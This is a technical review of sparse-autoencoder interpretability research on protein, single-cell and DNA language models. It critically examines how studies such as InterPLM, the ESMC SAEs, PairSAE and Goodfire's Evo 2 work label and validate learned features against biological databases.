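Enrichment tests can overstate how well a feature matches known biology. In the Gene Ontology, a gene that belongs to a narrow term also belongs to the broader terms above it, so one real overlap can produce several significant results. Kendiukhov's labelled Geneformer features average nearly eight significant results each, and many of these probably describe the same genes. A match to a very broad gene set, such as one for metabolism, can also be highly significant but give little information about what the feature represents.

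Well-studied genes have more labels than others. Claye and colleagues point out that 270 of the 1,200 genes they gave scGPT, and 5,113 of the 8,000 they gave scVI, had no biological process listed in the Gene Ontology. They call the resulting bias toward well-studied genes a "streetlight effect". A feature that responds only to highly expressed genes could look more biological than it is, because those genes are often well studied. Researchers could check for this by repeating the test on random lists of genes with similar expression and numbers of labels.

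### Descriptions written by language models

Simon and Zou could label fewer than 20% of their features with Swiss-Prot concepts. To describe more of them, they used Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a random sample of 1,200. For each feature, they gave Claude about 40 proteins with different levels of feature activation, each protein's Swiss-Prot record, and the residues where the feature was active. Claude then wrote a detailed description and a one-sentence summary of the feature.

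They then gave Claude the description and the records of other proteins, without the activations, and had it predict the feature's highest activation on each protein. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no linear relation. The median score was 0.72. The score was almost unrelated to how well a feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept (a correlation of 0.11), so the descriptions can be accurate for features that the concept labels don't cover.

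A description can get a high score on this test without being precise. The score concerns whole proteins, so the description doesn't have to identify which residues matter. The held-out proteins also include only about ten on which the feature is inactive, chosen at random. Suppose a feature is active on only one family of kinases, the enzymes that attach phosphate groups to proteins, but Claude describes it as detecting kinases in general. If 2% of the proteins are kinases, ten random proteins will include no kinases 82% of the time, and the test would then be unlikely to expose the mistake. Adding inactive proteins that fit the description would make the test much harder to pass.

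Another test, intruder detection, doesn't require a description of the feature. A person or language model sees, say, four proteins that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the odd one. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. A high success rate shows that the examples have something visible in common, although it might be as trivial as their length.

Studies of automatic description also tend to leave out the features that are hardest to describe. Simon and Zou excluded features with too few strongly activating proteins. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) samples features for description only after dropping those that are active almost everywhere or in fewer than ten proteins. These filters are reasonable, but the resulting scores apply only to the features that pass them.

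### Features that match nothing

A feature without a label may be noise from training the SAE, a technical signal in the data, or biology that the database doesn't contain. *RumiFold* (2026), which trains SAEs on a language model adapted to predict protein structure, calls its Swiss-Prot scores lower bounds because a missing annotation counts as an error. Missing annotations do lower measured precision, but choosing the best match among many raises the scores, so they may not be lower bounds overall.

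When a feature is active on a protein that lacks the expected label, researchers can often look for the label in another database. One of Simon and Zou's features activates at a fixed position in the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. It also activated strongly on a protein without that label in Swiss-Prot. InterPro already listed the motif for that protein, so the biology was known and only the Swiss-Prot label was missing. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, asked whether a standard search for similar sequences would also have found the motif, or whether TrEMBL, the automatically annotated part of UniProt, already listed it.

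The Boltz-1 study that uses shifted labels handles missing structural labels more systematically. Swiss-Prot marks helices and strands only where curators have experimental evidence, so a feature can activate on a real helix and still be counted as a false positive. The study rescores the same activations with DSSP, a program that uses the protein's three-dimensional structure to classify every residue as helix, strand or neither. If DSSP places a supposed false positive in a helix, the label was probably missing from Swiss-Prot.

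Cell models have no comparable way to fill in the labels. Kendiukhov tried two tests on his unlabelled Geneformer features. Only 2–3% formed groups with similar top genes, but 95–98.5% tended to be active alongside labelled features. The second result is weaker than it seems because he had sorted each layer's features into 6 to 12 large modules that covered at least 96% of them, so nearly any feature would share a module with a labelled one. He acknowledges this and concludes only that most of the unlabelled features are not random noise.

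Training a second SAE on other data is a better test for noise, since a direction that only reflects chance shouldn't reappear. The comparison has to allow for some variation in the top genes. Claye and colleagues trained SAEs on two collections of immune cells and found a pair of closely matching directions with no top-ten genes in common. Both lists included metallothioneins, a family of genes for metal-binding proteins, but one list had one of these genes and the other had six.

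A technical signal can also appear in a second dataset, so detecting it requires information about how the laboratory handled each cell. Claye and colleagues flag a feature as patient-specific if at least 70% of the cells that activate it come from one patient. Such a feature could reflect either the patient's biology or the processing of that sample, and splitting one sample between two laboratories would help to show which. A labelled feature that appears in both datasets can still be technical. One matching pair in their study responds to heat-shock genes, which cells switch on under stress, and breaking up tissue to isolate its cells can cause that stress.

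If a feature passes these checks and still has no label, it may represent unrecorded biology. One test that needs no new experiments is to label features with an old release of the Gene Ontology, then check whether later releases assign the top genes of unlabelled features to a common process more often than they do for random sets of genes. Laboratory experiments would give stronger evidence. For example, if a feature groups five known genes of a pathway with one uncharacterised gene, switching that gene off in living cells should disturb the pathway.

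## What do sparse autoencoders find in protein models?

Simon and Zou devised their comparison with Swiss-Prot for InterPLM, which began as a 2024 preprint and later appeared in *Nature Methods*. In the preprint, they trained an SAE with 10,240 features on each of the six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters and represents each residue with 320 numbers. Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a Swiss-Prot concept, and the features covered up to 143 of the 433 concepts. When they scored the model's own 320 coordinates in the same way, at most 46 in a layer matched a concept, and those covered only 15.

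The numbers of matching units exaggerate the SAE's advantage, because an SAE with 32 times as many units has more chances to match. Of the available units, 25% of features match a concept, compared with 14% of coordinates. The number of units is a less convincing explanation for the wider range of concepts that features match. Simon and Zou also shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained SAEs on the shuffled model. None of the resulting features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds tracked a single type of amino acid. The shuffled model still gives every alanine the same starting vector, so an SAE can find alanine without ESM-2's training, whereas finding a zinc finger evidently depends on it.

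Simon and Zou take the poor scores of single coordinates as a sign that ESM-2 stores most concepts in superposition. They may well be right, but 143 directions could all be at right angles to each other in 320 dimensions. If those directions were rotated away from the coordinate axes, single coordinates would score just as badly without superposition. A dictionary of only 320 directions, all at right angles, would help distinguish the two explanations.

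The matches include active sites, zinc fingers, disulfide bonds, phosphorylated residues and the short segments that direct a protein to the mitochondria. When Simon and Zou grouped features with similar directions, one group contained three features for the binding site of kinases. One was active on a helix and strand just before the catalytic loop, and the others on different regions near the loop. Each was also strongly active on the proteins that most activated the other two, so the three seem to mark different parts of similar kinases.

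Another group found three features that matched the barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, which sit in the outer membrane of some bacteria. Only one was specific to these receptors, with an F1 score of 0.998. The other two, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611, were also active on other barrel-shaped proteins. All three count as matches to the same concept, although "beta barrel" would be a better name for the last two.

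*Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an SAE that a different group trained on the same small model. This group too found features related to zinc fingers, and used them to steer the model's output. Zinc fingers are an easy case because their cysteines and histidines occur at regular spacings, but it is reassuring that both groups found related features.

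### Sites, families and whole proteins

A protein family is a set of proteins that share a common ancestor. They usually have similar structures and often have similar functions. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) concluded in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* that protein models represent each protein with a combination of generic features and features specific to its family. The preprint for their InterProt project, *Interpreting features in protein language models using sparse autoencoders* (2025), reports that many features are strongly active only on particular families.

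This distinction affects how to read an F1 score. Suppose 20 unrelated families, all equally common, have a zinc-binding site. A feature that detects the site in only one of them has perfect precision but a recall of 0.05, so its F1 is about 0.1 and it doesn't count as a match. The same feature would score 1.0 against a label for that one family. F1 is highest when a feature is as broad as the label. A feature with a low score for "zinc-binding site" may still respond to zinc binding. Nor does a high score for a family show that the feature responds to everything the family has in common.

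Gujral, Bafna and colleagues studied whole proteins as well as residues in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (*PNAS*, 2025). A feature of a protein's pooled embedding can't locate a binding site, but it is easier to compare with the Gene Ontology, which assigns functions to whole proteins. Gujral and colleagues found many associations between the two. According to MIT News, the features most often represented protein families and certain functions, including several metabolic and biosynthetic processes.

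It is hard to tell whether a feature detects a protein family or a function. Related proteins usually share functions, and databases often copy annotations from one relative to another, so a feature that detects a family will also match the family's Gene Ontology terms. Convergent evolution can help distinguish the two. Trypsin and subtilisin, for instance, both cut proteins with the same three catalytic residues, but they evolved independently and have different folds. A feature that detects the reaction should be active on both enzymes, while a feature that detects one of the families should be active on only one.

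### What a larger model adds

Parsan and colleagues compared the small ESM-2 with a version of 3 billion parameters, using dictionaries of 20,480 features and an average of 100 active features per residue. Out of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts, the features of the larger model matched 233 with an F1 above 0.5. Those of the smaller one matched 95 with a TopK SAE and 72 with a Matryoshka SAE. For the TopK SAEs, the main categories were:

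| Type of concept | Concepts tested | Matched, 8 million parameters | Matched, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 72 | 195 |
| Regions | 55 | 13 | 20 |
| Motifs | 37 | 3 | 5 |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 2 | 5 |

The larger model gained 138 concepts, of which a net 123 were domains and only two were short motifs. It therefore seems to distinguish many more kinds of domain, as one would expect if it had room to store more families.

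Some of the gap may come from the SAEs. The SAEs for both models had the same dictionary size and number of active features, although the small model has 320 numbers per residue and the large one has 2,560. These settings may suit the large model better. Simon and Zou matched a third of their concepts in the same small model, while Parsan and colleagues matched a fifth at best. The two studies used different proteins and concept lists, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the true effect of scale is smaller than the difference between 95 and 233. With only two model sizes, we also can't tell whether the gain continues or levels off.

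The larger model is also useful for this research because ESMFold, a structure predictor, takes its embeddings as input. ESMFold normally combines all the layers, but Parsan and colleagues zeroed every layer except the last and then replaced that layer with the SAE's reconstruction. They measured error as the root-mean-square distance between matching backbone atoms in the predicted and experimental structures. On 17 proteins, the error averaged 15.1 ångströms without any ESM-2 embeddings, 2.9 with only the last layer and 3.2 with its reconstruction. Between 8 and 32 active features per residue were enough to predict reasonable structures.

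So the features together retain most of the information ESMFold needs to predict structures, at least for these proteins, which the researchers had filtered partly by how well ESMFold predicted them. But accurate reconstruction is not evidence that the individual features are meaningful.

It also leaves open how ESMFold turns the embeddings into a structure. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) trains SAEs inside ESMFold's trunk, the network that does this, and controls for residue identity. This control is necessary because amino acids are more common in some structural contexts than others. For example, leucine, isoleucine and valine are usually buried in a protein's core, so a feature that seems to detect buried residues might only detect those three amino acids. To tell the difference, researchers should test the feature on leucines at the surface and on buried residues of other types.

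### The ESMC features and the ESM Atlas

Biohub released SAEs for its ESMC models in 2026, along with the preprint *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*. The main SAE works on layer 60 of the largest ESMC model, which has 6 billion parameters and, according to Biohub's *ESMC 6B* model card, 80 layers. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* explains that embeddings three-quarters of the way through a model often work best across different tasks. The SAE has 16,384 features, of which 64 are active on each residue.

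Biohub chose how many features its sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would have. Its *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* describes finding "16,384 features that organize protein biology across every level of complexity", from the sequence to the folded structure. Biohub also trained SAEs on the same layer with 8,192 to 131,072 features. The larger SAEs may split a feature for metal-binding sites into separate features for zinc fingers, iron–sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops.

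Language-model agents wrote a description of each feature in the main SAE. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies the language model as GPT-5 and lists 3,096 features for structural motifs, 2,984 for ligand-binding sites, 2,254 for domains and 1,189 for catalytic function, but only 269 for sequence motifs. These categories come from the descriptions, so they depend on how GPT-5 interpreted each feature's examples.

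For example, one feature that Hu and colleagues highlight is described as a phosphate-binding loop with the pattern GXXXXGK followed by T or S, where X is any amino acid. The loop is a structure, but a text search could find the pattern. If all amino acids were equally common, the pattern would occur by chance at about one position in 80,000, so most proteins that have it probably do have the loop. Testing whether the feature detects more than the pattern would require checking how it responds to proteins with the pattern but no loop, and to loops with a slightly different sequence.

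Biohub used the features to build the ESM Atlas, a map of 6.8 billion protein sequences with 1.1 billion predicted structures. The Atlas places proteins near each other when they have similar features, even if their sequences differ. This could reveal relatives that have diverged too far for a sequence search to find, or unrelated proteins that evolved the same characteristic. Biohub says the Atlas shows evolutionary links between gene-editing enzymes in distant branches of life that existing databases had missed.

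For this SAE, Biohub also provides statistics for weighting the features:

normalised activation = (activation / highest activation) × log(N / f)

Here N is the number of proteins in a large reference set and f is the number in which the feature is active. A feature found in 1% of proteins gets 6.6 times the weight of one found in half of them. The weighting makes comparisons more specific, because sharing a rare feature is stronger evidence of a relationship than sharing a common one, such as a feature for helices. It also gives more influence to family-specific features, which are usually rarer than generic ones.

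The Atlas's predicted structures are not fully independent evidence for these links, because the structure predictor, ESMFold2, uses embeddings from ESMC, the same model the features come from. If ESMC mistakenly gives two unrelated proteins similar embeddings, they could have both similar features and similar predicted structures. An experimental structure, or a prediction from a model that doesn't use ESMC, would be a better check.

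### Using local shape as a label

Databases describe only part of what residues have in common. In August 2026, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee tested another kind of label in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*. Using predicted structures from the AlphaFold database, they described the backbone around each residue with 44 numbers, calculated over a window of 21 residues. The numbers include how sharply the backbone bends and twists, how flat it is and how many contacts it makes, along with rough measures of its amino acid composition. For each feature of an SAE trained on the small ESM-2, they trained a classifier to predict from these numbers where the feature is active.

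To test each result, they shuffled the active positions within each protein 100 times and checked whether the classifier did better on the real positions. They ran similar tests for sequence motifs, position in the chain and InterPro labels. The table gives the percentage of features with a significant association:

| Layer | Local geometry | Sequence motif | Position in chain | InterPro label of the residue | Any method |
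|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.4 | 69.3 | 62.2 | 42.0 | 86.5 |
| 4 | 92.8 | 77.6 | 79.2 | 61.5 | 93.5 |
| 6 | 94.5 | 77.2 | 71.4 | 67.7 | 94.6 |

Predictions from geometry significantly beat the shuffled data for 94% of the features in the last layer, but the researchers warn that a significant prediction can still be poor, so this doesn't show that geometry explains those features. Their score is roughly the average precision across all possible thresholds. Since a typical feature is active on about 1% of a protein's residues, random guessing scores about 0.01. A classifier that scored 0.05 would do five times better than guessing and could easily be significant, yet about 95% of the residues it picked would be wrong.

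The comparison between columns is also uneven, because the geometric classifier can combine 44 numbers in complicated ways while the InterPro test has to use a single label. Some of the 44 numbers describe amino acids, so the classifier isn't purely geometric. A fairer test would give an equally flexible classifier only the amino acids in the same window and measure how much the geometry adds.

The more useful result is that some features with the same InterPro label are active on differently shaped parts of the domain, so researchers can use geometry to tell them apart. This fits with Simon and Zou's kinase features, which marked different parts of one binding site. The researchers also applied geometric labels from known proteins to some metagenomic proteins, which come from DNA collected in the environment and often have no database labels.

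### Features that involve two residues

A structure predictor has to represent relationships between residues, such as which ones touch. Boltz-2 predicts the joint structure of a protein and the molecules bound to it, a task called co-folding. It keeps a vector for each token, as ESM-2 does, and another for each pair of tokens. A complex with 500 tokens therefore has 250,000 pair vectors, and an ordinary SAE would produce a separate list of features for each one.

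Migliorini and colleagues designed PairSAE to describe both kinds of vector with one set of features per token. They first compress the table of pairs into a short summary of each token's role in it, as a row and as a column. The encoder reads this summary together with the token's own vector. If hᵢ is the resulting list of activations for token i, the decoder reconstructs the vector for the pair (i, j) as

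ẑᵢⱼ = R hᵢ + C hⱼ + b,

where R and C are learned matrices and b is an offset.

The features include one for disulfide bonds (token-level F1 of 0.79), one for protein segments that cross a membrane (0.58) and one for the active site of proteases such as HIV's (0.93). The protease example is a good test of the method because the active site of HIV protease forms where two copies of the protein meet.

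The decoder, however, can't represent every kind of relationship between residues. Suppose cysteine 1 is bonded to cysteine 2, and cysteine 3 to cysteine 4. Because each reconstruction is a sum of one term for the row and one for the column, ẑ₁₂ + ẑ₃₄ always equals ẑ₁₄ + ẑ₃₂. The reconstructions therefore can't be high for both bonded pairs and low for the unbonded ones. PairSAE can detect that a cysteine has a partner, but its reconstruction can't fully record which cysteine that is. Identifying such partners is a substantial part of what pair vectors are used for in folding research.

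In one layer of Boltz-2, PairSAE's features matched 29.1% of the concepts when Migliorini and colleagues calculated recall by token, and 53.2% when a single hit anywhere in the complex was enough. A 650-million-parameter ESM-2 scored 0.8% and 19.7%. This doesn't show that co-folding models have more interpretable embeddings, because the comparison used single coordinates for ESM-2 and SAE features for Boltz-2. In InterPLM, switching from coordinates to features within one model raised the number of matched concepts almost tenfold.

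PairSAE also found features that are active on the small molecules rather than the protein. These were prominent among the features that best predicted Boltz-2's estimate of how tightly a molecule binds, but the researchers had too few small-molecule annotations to say what these features represent.

### Training with the annotations

Liu, Lei and colleagues developed *ProtSAE* so that some features would correspond to concepts chosen in advance, such as zinc binding. They reserve features for these concepts and leave the rest free. The training loss then has three parts:

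loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ × label error + λ₂ × ontology error

The label error measures how badly a linear classifier predicts the chosen concepts from the embedding. The ontology error penalises violations of known relationships between concepts, for instance if the model places a narrow function outside the broader one that contains it.

Each reserved feature takes its encoder direction from the classifier. Liu and colleagues let the reconstruction error change the feature's scale but not its direction. The feature is in effect a linear probe inserted into the dictionary, so a match with its own concept mostly shows that the probe worked. This is evidence that the embedding contains the concept, but a separate probe could have provided it. Matches in InterPLM are interesting because they are evidence that concepts emerge from the structure of the embeddings without labels, which a reserved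 feature's match with its own concept doesn't show.

Liu and colleagues report that ProtSAE's features match biological concepts better than those of ordinary SAEs. This is expected, since only ProtSAE was trained on the annotations. Comparing ProtSAE with ordinary probes on held-out proteins with no close relatives in the training set would be more informative.

One design choice in ProtSAE suggests that its concepts are not the most natural units for describing the embeddings. In early versions, the SAE reconstructed embeddings mainly from the free features, not the reserved ones. Liu and colleagues therefore required a concept's feature to be at least as active as the average free feature whenever the classifier gave that concept a probability above 50%. This is sensible for getting a dependable direction to steer the model toward a given function, but it wouldn't have been necessary if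 sparse reconstruction had favoured these directions.

### Knowledge of folding or recall of motifs?

A feature may match a structural label because the model has learned something general about how protein chains fold, or because it has memorised which structures usually go with familiar sequences. Zhang and colleagues argued for memorisation in *PNAS* in 2024. They found that structure predictors based on protein language models gave physically unrealistic structures for some isoforms, which are alternative versions of a protein that may lack whole segments. The predictors seemed to keep the familiar shape even when part of what held it together was missing.

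Zhang and colleagues developed a method called the categorical Jacobian to study how ESM-2 predicts contacts. It replaces the residue at one position with each of the 20 amino acids and records how the model's scores for all 20 change at every other position. This gives a 20 × 20 table for each pair of positions. The overall size of the numbers in the table measures how strongly the two positions depend on each other, and the strongest pairs are the predicted contacts. Zhang and colleagues found that these dependencies resembled the ones in older statistical models, which biologists fit to many related sequences to find residues that mutate together. They also hid most of a protein from ESM-2 and found that it recovered contacts best from short, continuous windows of sequence. They concluded that the model stores pairs of motifs that tend to touch.

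Nainani and colleagues propose a more detailed version of this account in a 2025 preprint, *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction in protein language models*. On this view, short motifs help the model recognise a domain, and recognising it leads the model to predict the domain's contacts.

Much of the SAE evidence is consistent with this. InterProt found many family-specific features, and the gains in the larger ESM-2 were mostly in domains. *RumiFold* labelled 13.7% of the features in one of its models, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. Most of the labelled features detect a family or domain by activating on a few residues of each member. Parsan and colleagues replaced ESM-2's embeddings with SAE reconstructions and applied the categorical Jacobian, and the accuracy of the resulting contacts stayed close to that of the original model.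 The SAE therefore preserved the dependencies between positions, whatever their origin.

The labels bias these results toward protein families, though. More than half of the concepts Parsan and colleagues tested were domains, which curators often recognise by sequence similarity. A feature for a general principle of folding, such as the alternation of buried and exposed residues in a strand, may match no Swiss-Prot label. It would then be counted among the unlabelled features, which are the majority in most of these studies.

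Several findings suggest that the models represent more than family membership. Two of Simon and Zou's features respond to beta barrels beyond the TonB-dependent receptors. Local geometry separates features that share a database label. In *RumiFold*, training the model to predict structures added features for specific sites. The original ESMC embeddings had more labelled features overall, but most were for families. This difference suggests that what a model represents depends on its training task, and that predicting amino acids alone favours family recognition.

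None of this rules out recall. Many bacterial beta barrels may share a distant ancestor, and residues with similar local geometry often have similar local sequences. Biohub goes further, claiming that ESMC has internalised the rules by which proteins fold and function. It cites proteins designed with ESMFold2 that bind their targets in the laboratory and have little similarity to known sequences. That low similarity makes it unlikely that the system copied whole proteins, but it could have combined familiar motifs in new ways. ESMFold2 was also trained to predict structures, so its successes don't show what ESMC learned from sequences alone.

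The disagreement is partly about what counts as knowledge. A model that has stored a large library of motifs that touch in folded proteins has real information about structure. For a protein with thousands of known relatives, it may make the same prediction as a model that has learned the physical forces involved, but their predictions should differ in unfamiliar cases. Researchers could test structural features on artificial proteins that fold but have no natural relatives, so that family membership can't help. They could also return to the isoforms that concerned Zhang and colleagues and remove a segment that the fold depends on. A feature that tracks the folded structure should then change at residues far from the deletion, while a motif detector should stay active as long as its own motif is intact.

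## How does the DNA model Evo 2 represent genes and species?

Unlike protein models, which receive amino acids, Evo 2 receives only DNA, in which three letters in a row (a codon) specify each amino acid. It therefore has to infer where a gene begins and what protein it codes for. Researchers have searched its embeddings for features of genes and, because its training data span many species, for information about how those species are related.

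### The sparse autoencoder on layer 26

Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, worked with Arc Institute to train SAEs on several layers of Evo 2. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* focuses on layer 26 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter model. At that layer, each nucleotide is represented by a vector of 4,096 numbers, and Goodfire trained a BatchTopK SAE with eight times as many features (32,768). Half of the training data came from eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus, and half from bacteria and other prokaryotes, so that the SAE would learn both features specific to one group and features common to the two. The Evo 2 paper used this SAE, and its weights are released as *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*.

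Goodfire chose layer 26 because its features looked the most biologically interesting on a first inspection. That method could favour concepts the inspectors already knew, but an independent benchmark supports the choice. *GUANinE v1.1 reveals complementarity of supervised and genomic language models* found that embeddings from layer 26 performed best across its tasks and that performance dropped sharply in deeper layers. Goodfire thinks such a late layer works well because Evo 2 has only four main letters to choose from, so it needs few layers to turn its computation into a prediction. The GUANinE researchers instead suspect that a peculiarity of Evo 2's architecture causes the drop, because no other model they tested showed the same one.

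Goodfire describes features for coding sequences, for the genes of RNA molecules that help make proteins, and for DNA that came from viruses. Others mark the boundaries between exons, the parts of a gene that stay in the final RNA, and introns, which the cell cuts out. Arc Institute's account of the 2026 *Nature* publication also lists binding sites for transcription factors.

Goodfire also found features for helices and strands, which is more surprising because these shapes are in the protein, two steps removed from the DNA. In one region of the *E. coli* genome, the helix and strand features line up with the structure AlphaFold 3 predicts for the protein encoded by *tufB*. Goodfire says this demonstrates Evo 2's "deep understanding" of how DNA affects RNA and proteins.

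One well-chosen gene can't show that. As in protein models, amino acid composition could produce part of the pattern. Every codon with a T in the middle specifies a water-avoiding amino acid, and two of these, valine and isoleucine, are especially common in beta strands. A feature that responded to a middle T would therefore be active on many beta strands without representing their shape.

### Starting from the concept

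Simon and Zou started from each protein feature and looked for a matching label. The Evo 2 team also worked in the other direction, choosing a concept and searching for its features. The blog post *contrastive feature search* explains the method. To find features for coding sequence, for example, researchers run a stretch of perhaps 100,000 letters through Evo 2 and the SAE, then calculate for each feature

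score = average activation in coding DNA − average activation in non-coding DNA.

They keep the ten or so features with the highest scores and check them with F1. Suppose the DNA comes from *E. coli*, and one feature represents bacterial DNA in general. If its average activation is 3.0 in both coding and non-coding DNA, subtracting one from the other gives a score of 0. A feature with averages of 1.2 and 0.1 scores 1.1. Without the subtraction, the bacterial feature would rank first.

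This method works well for concepts a DNA model would almost have to learn, such as the repeating three-letter pattern of coding sequence, but it can't discover a concept nobody thought to look for. The raw difference also favours features with large activations. A feature that rises from 10 to 12 in coding DNA scores twice as high as one that rises from 0 to 1, although the second may be the better detector. The F1 check should identify the better detector if it is still among the ten.

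Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* displays such features on 100 bacterial genomes and ranks the features by how accurately they classify known elements. It describes many of the F1 scores as "very high" without giving figures, but an independent group has published numbers for one feature.

### A test of the prophage feature

A prophage is a viral genome inserted into a bacterium's chromosome. The Evo 2 team associated feature 19746 with prophages across bacteria and archaea. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on detecting viral DNA, tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes from 47 species, in which experts had located 386 prophages.

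In some genomes the feature was active almost only in the prophages, but in others it had a noisy background or was active mostly outside the prophages. Lindsey and colleagues smoothed the signal, merged neighbouring hits and calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for chance. The feature averaged 0.636. A classifier trained on Evo 2's embeddings reached 0.680, and geNomad, an established tool that also searches for known viral genes, reached 0.794.

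A single feature learned without labels therefore did nearly as well as a classifier trained on labelled viral and bacterial DNA. This is good evidence that the feature is related to prophages, but it doesn't show that the feature detects them in general, because it did well only on average and failed on some genomes. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Evo 2 may have been trained on too little DNA from some bacterial groups, or that it spreads the prophage signal over several features. Adding the other top features from a contrastive search would be an easy way to test the second idea.

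The labels are also incomplete. The researchers reviewed 305 unlabelled regions that at least two DNA models had flagged, and judged 22 to be likely prophages. Many others contained genomic islands or similar pieces of DNA that move between bacteria, often with the same integration genes as viruses. A feature for mobile DNA in general would be active on these as well as on prophages, so testing feature 19746 on these regions would help show what it represents.

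### A small test on plants and mammals

In October 2026, the CAIRN Institute, a little-known group that maps how genes control one another, published a test of the same SAE in a blog post, *Can a DNA Language Model Tell You Where a Gene Starts?* (2026). The test used 1,500 snippets of DNA, each 200 letters long, from thale cress (*Arabidopsis*), potato, rice, human and mouse. Each species supplied 100 promoters, 100 stretches from the start of genes and 100 from between genes. A promoter is the DNA just before a gene, where much of the control over the gene's activity takes place.

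CAIRN trained simple classifiers on the SAE features and scored them by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers could tell promoters from genes in thale cress (0.889) and potato (0.763), less well in rice (0.636), and hardly at all in human (0.545) or mouse (0.500). Species were much easier to tell apart. The score was 1.000 for every plant against every animal, and for rice against each of the other two plants. It was 0.906 for thale cress against potato and 0.774 for human against mouse.

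The weak results for mammals may reflect the test more than Evo 2. Many human promoters lie in stretches rich in C and G that continue past the start of the gene, so even a good model could have trouble distinguishing the promoter from the gene sample. Snippets of 200 letters also give Evo 2 very little context. CAIRN would have needed longer inputs, and a baseline that only counts letters, to conclude that the features lack this information.

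CAIRN Institute most wanted to know whether a promoter's features show if a transcription factor switches the gene on or off. With 50 genes of each kind, the AUC was 0.506 in thale cress and 0.570 in human. Guessing would usually score between about 0.39 and 0.61 at this sample size, so both results are consistent with chance, but neither rules out a weak signal. CAIRN points out that there is also a biological reason to expect failure, because one factor can activate a promoter that another represses.

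CAIRN claims that the number of strongly differing features follows the evolutionary distance between two species, which is hard to reconcile with its own counts. Human and mouse differ in 3,565 features but thale cress and potato in only 345, even though the two plants diverged slightly earlier and were easier to tell apart. The counts also can't be right if at most 64 features are active on a snippet, as CAIRN states. To differ that strongly, a feature has to be active on at least 13 of one species' 50 snippets, and 100 snippets with at most 64 active features each allow fewer than 500 such features. CAIRN probably means 64 per DNA letter. These problems and the lack of peer review make the test weak evidence, but the perfect separation of distant species is consistent with Goodfire's more detailed work on bacteria.

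### Why relatedness may need a manifold

A model can distinguish species without representing how they are related. To capture those relationships, Evo 2 would have to represent something like a family tree, which biologists call a phylogeny.

An SAE could describe a tree with one feature for every group of related species. A tree of 2,400 species that splits in two at each branching point contains about 2,400 such groups. Each species would activate the features of all the groups it belongs to. These features would show the species' place in the classification, but researchers would also have to compare the features' directions to learn how long the branches are or which groups are close to one another.

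Continuous properties can cause a similar problem. The share of G and C in a bacterial genome ranges from below 25% to above 70%. If embeddings follow a curve as this share rises, the SAE has to divide the range among several features, as it would for the cell cycle.

A manifold is a shape that looks flat up close, such as a curve or the surface of a ball. The geodesic distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them that stays on the manifold. On a half circle of radius 1, the two ends are 2 apart in a straight line but 3.14 apart along the curve. For points ten degrees apart, the two distances differ by about 0.1%. Researchers can therefore estimate a long geodesic distance by adding up the straight-line distances between many neighbouring points along the path.

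Earlier work had found manifolds of this kind in language models, such as circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. A phylogeny branches, so it is a much more complicated shape to look for.

### Goodfire's search for the bacterial tree

Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025), a research update on the company's website, compares embeddings of more than 2,400 bacterial species with the evolutionary tree in the Genome Taxonomy Database (GTDB). The tree is based on 120 genes that nearly all bacteria have. The distance between two species on the tree is the total length of the branches that connect them, which reflects how many mutations separate their versions of these genes.

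Goodfire's researchers sampled stretches of 4,000 letters at random from each genome, independently for each species, until they covered about 5% of it. If they had given Evo 2 the same gene from every species, related species would have had similar embeddings just because the inputs were similar. They took the embeddings from layer 24, where linear probes had predicted taxonomic groups best, and used only the last 2,000 letters of each stretch so that Evo 2 had enough context. They then averaged these embeddings into one vector per species, which should largely remove anything specific to one gene. For a genome of 4 million letters, this means averaging 100,000 embeddings from 50 stretches.

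The next step was to build a nearest-neighbour graph, in which each species is a point joined by lines to the K species whose embeddings are closest in angle. The length of each line is the angle between the two embeddings, and the distance between two species is the length of the shortest path along the lines.

Four imaginary species illustrate the method. A and B are on one side of the tree, and C and D are on the other. The branches leading to A and D are each 0.30 long, those leading to B and C are each 0.05, and the branch connecting the two sides is 0.35.

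| Pair | Distance in the tree | Angle between embeddings | Shortest route in the graph (K = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.35 | 14° | 14° |
| C–D | 0.35 | 14° | 14° |
| B–C | 0.45 | 18° | 18° |
| A–C | 0.70 | 27° | 27° |
| B–D | 0.70 | 27° | 27° |
| A–D | 0.95 | 33° | 41° |

With K = 1, lines join A to B and C to D, but no route connects the two pairs. With K = 2, lines join every pair except A and D. The shortest route from A to D goes through C and measures 27 + 14 = 41 degrees. The closest pairs have 40 degrees for each unit of tree distance. At that rate, A and D would be 38 degrees apart, so the direct angle is 5 degrees too small and the route is 3 degrees too long. With K = 3, a line also joins A and D, so the graph only reproduces the original angles.

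Goodfire used the smallest K that connected all the species, which was 27. At K = 26, at least one cluster of 27 or more species must have been cut off because each member's 26 nearest neighbours were all inside the cluster. At K = 27, every route out of such a cluster has to use one of a few lines, so its distances to the rest of the tree are less dependable.

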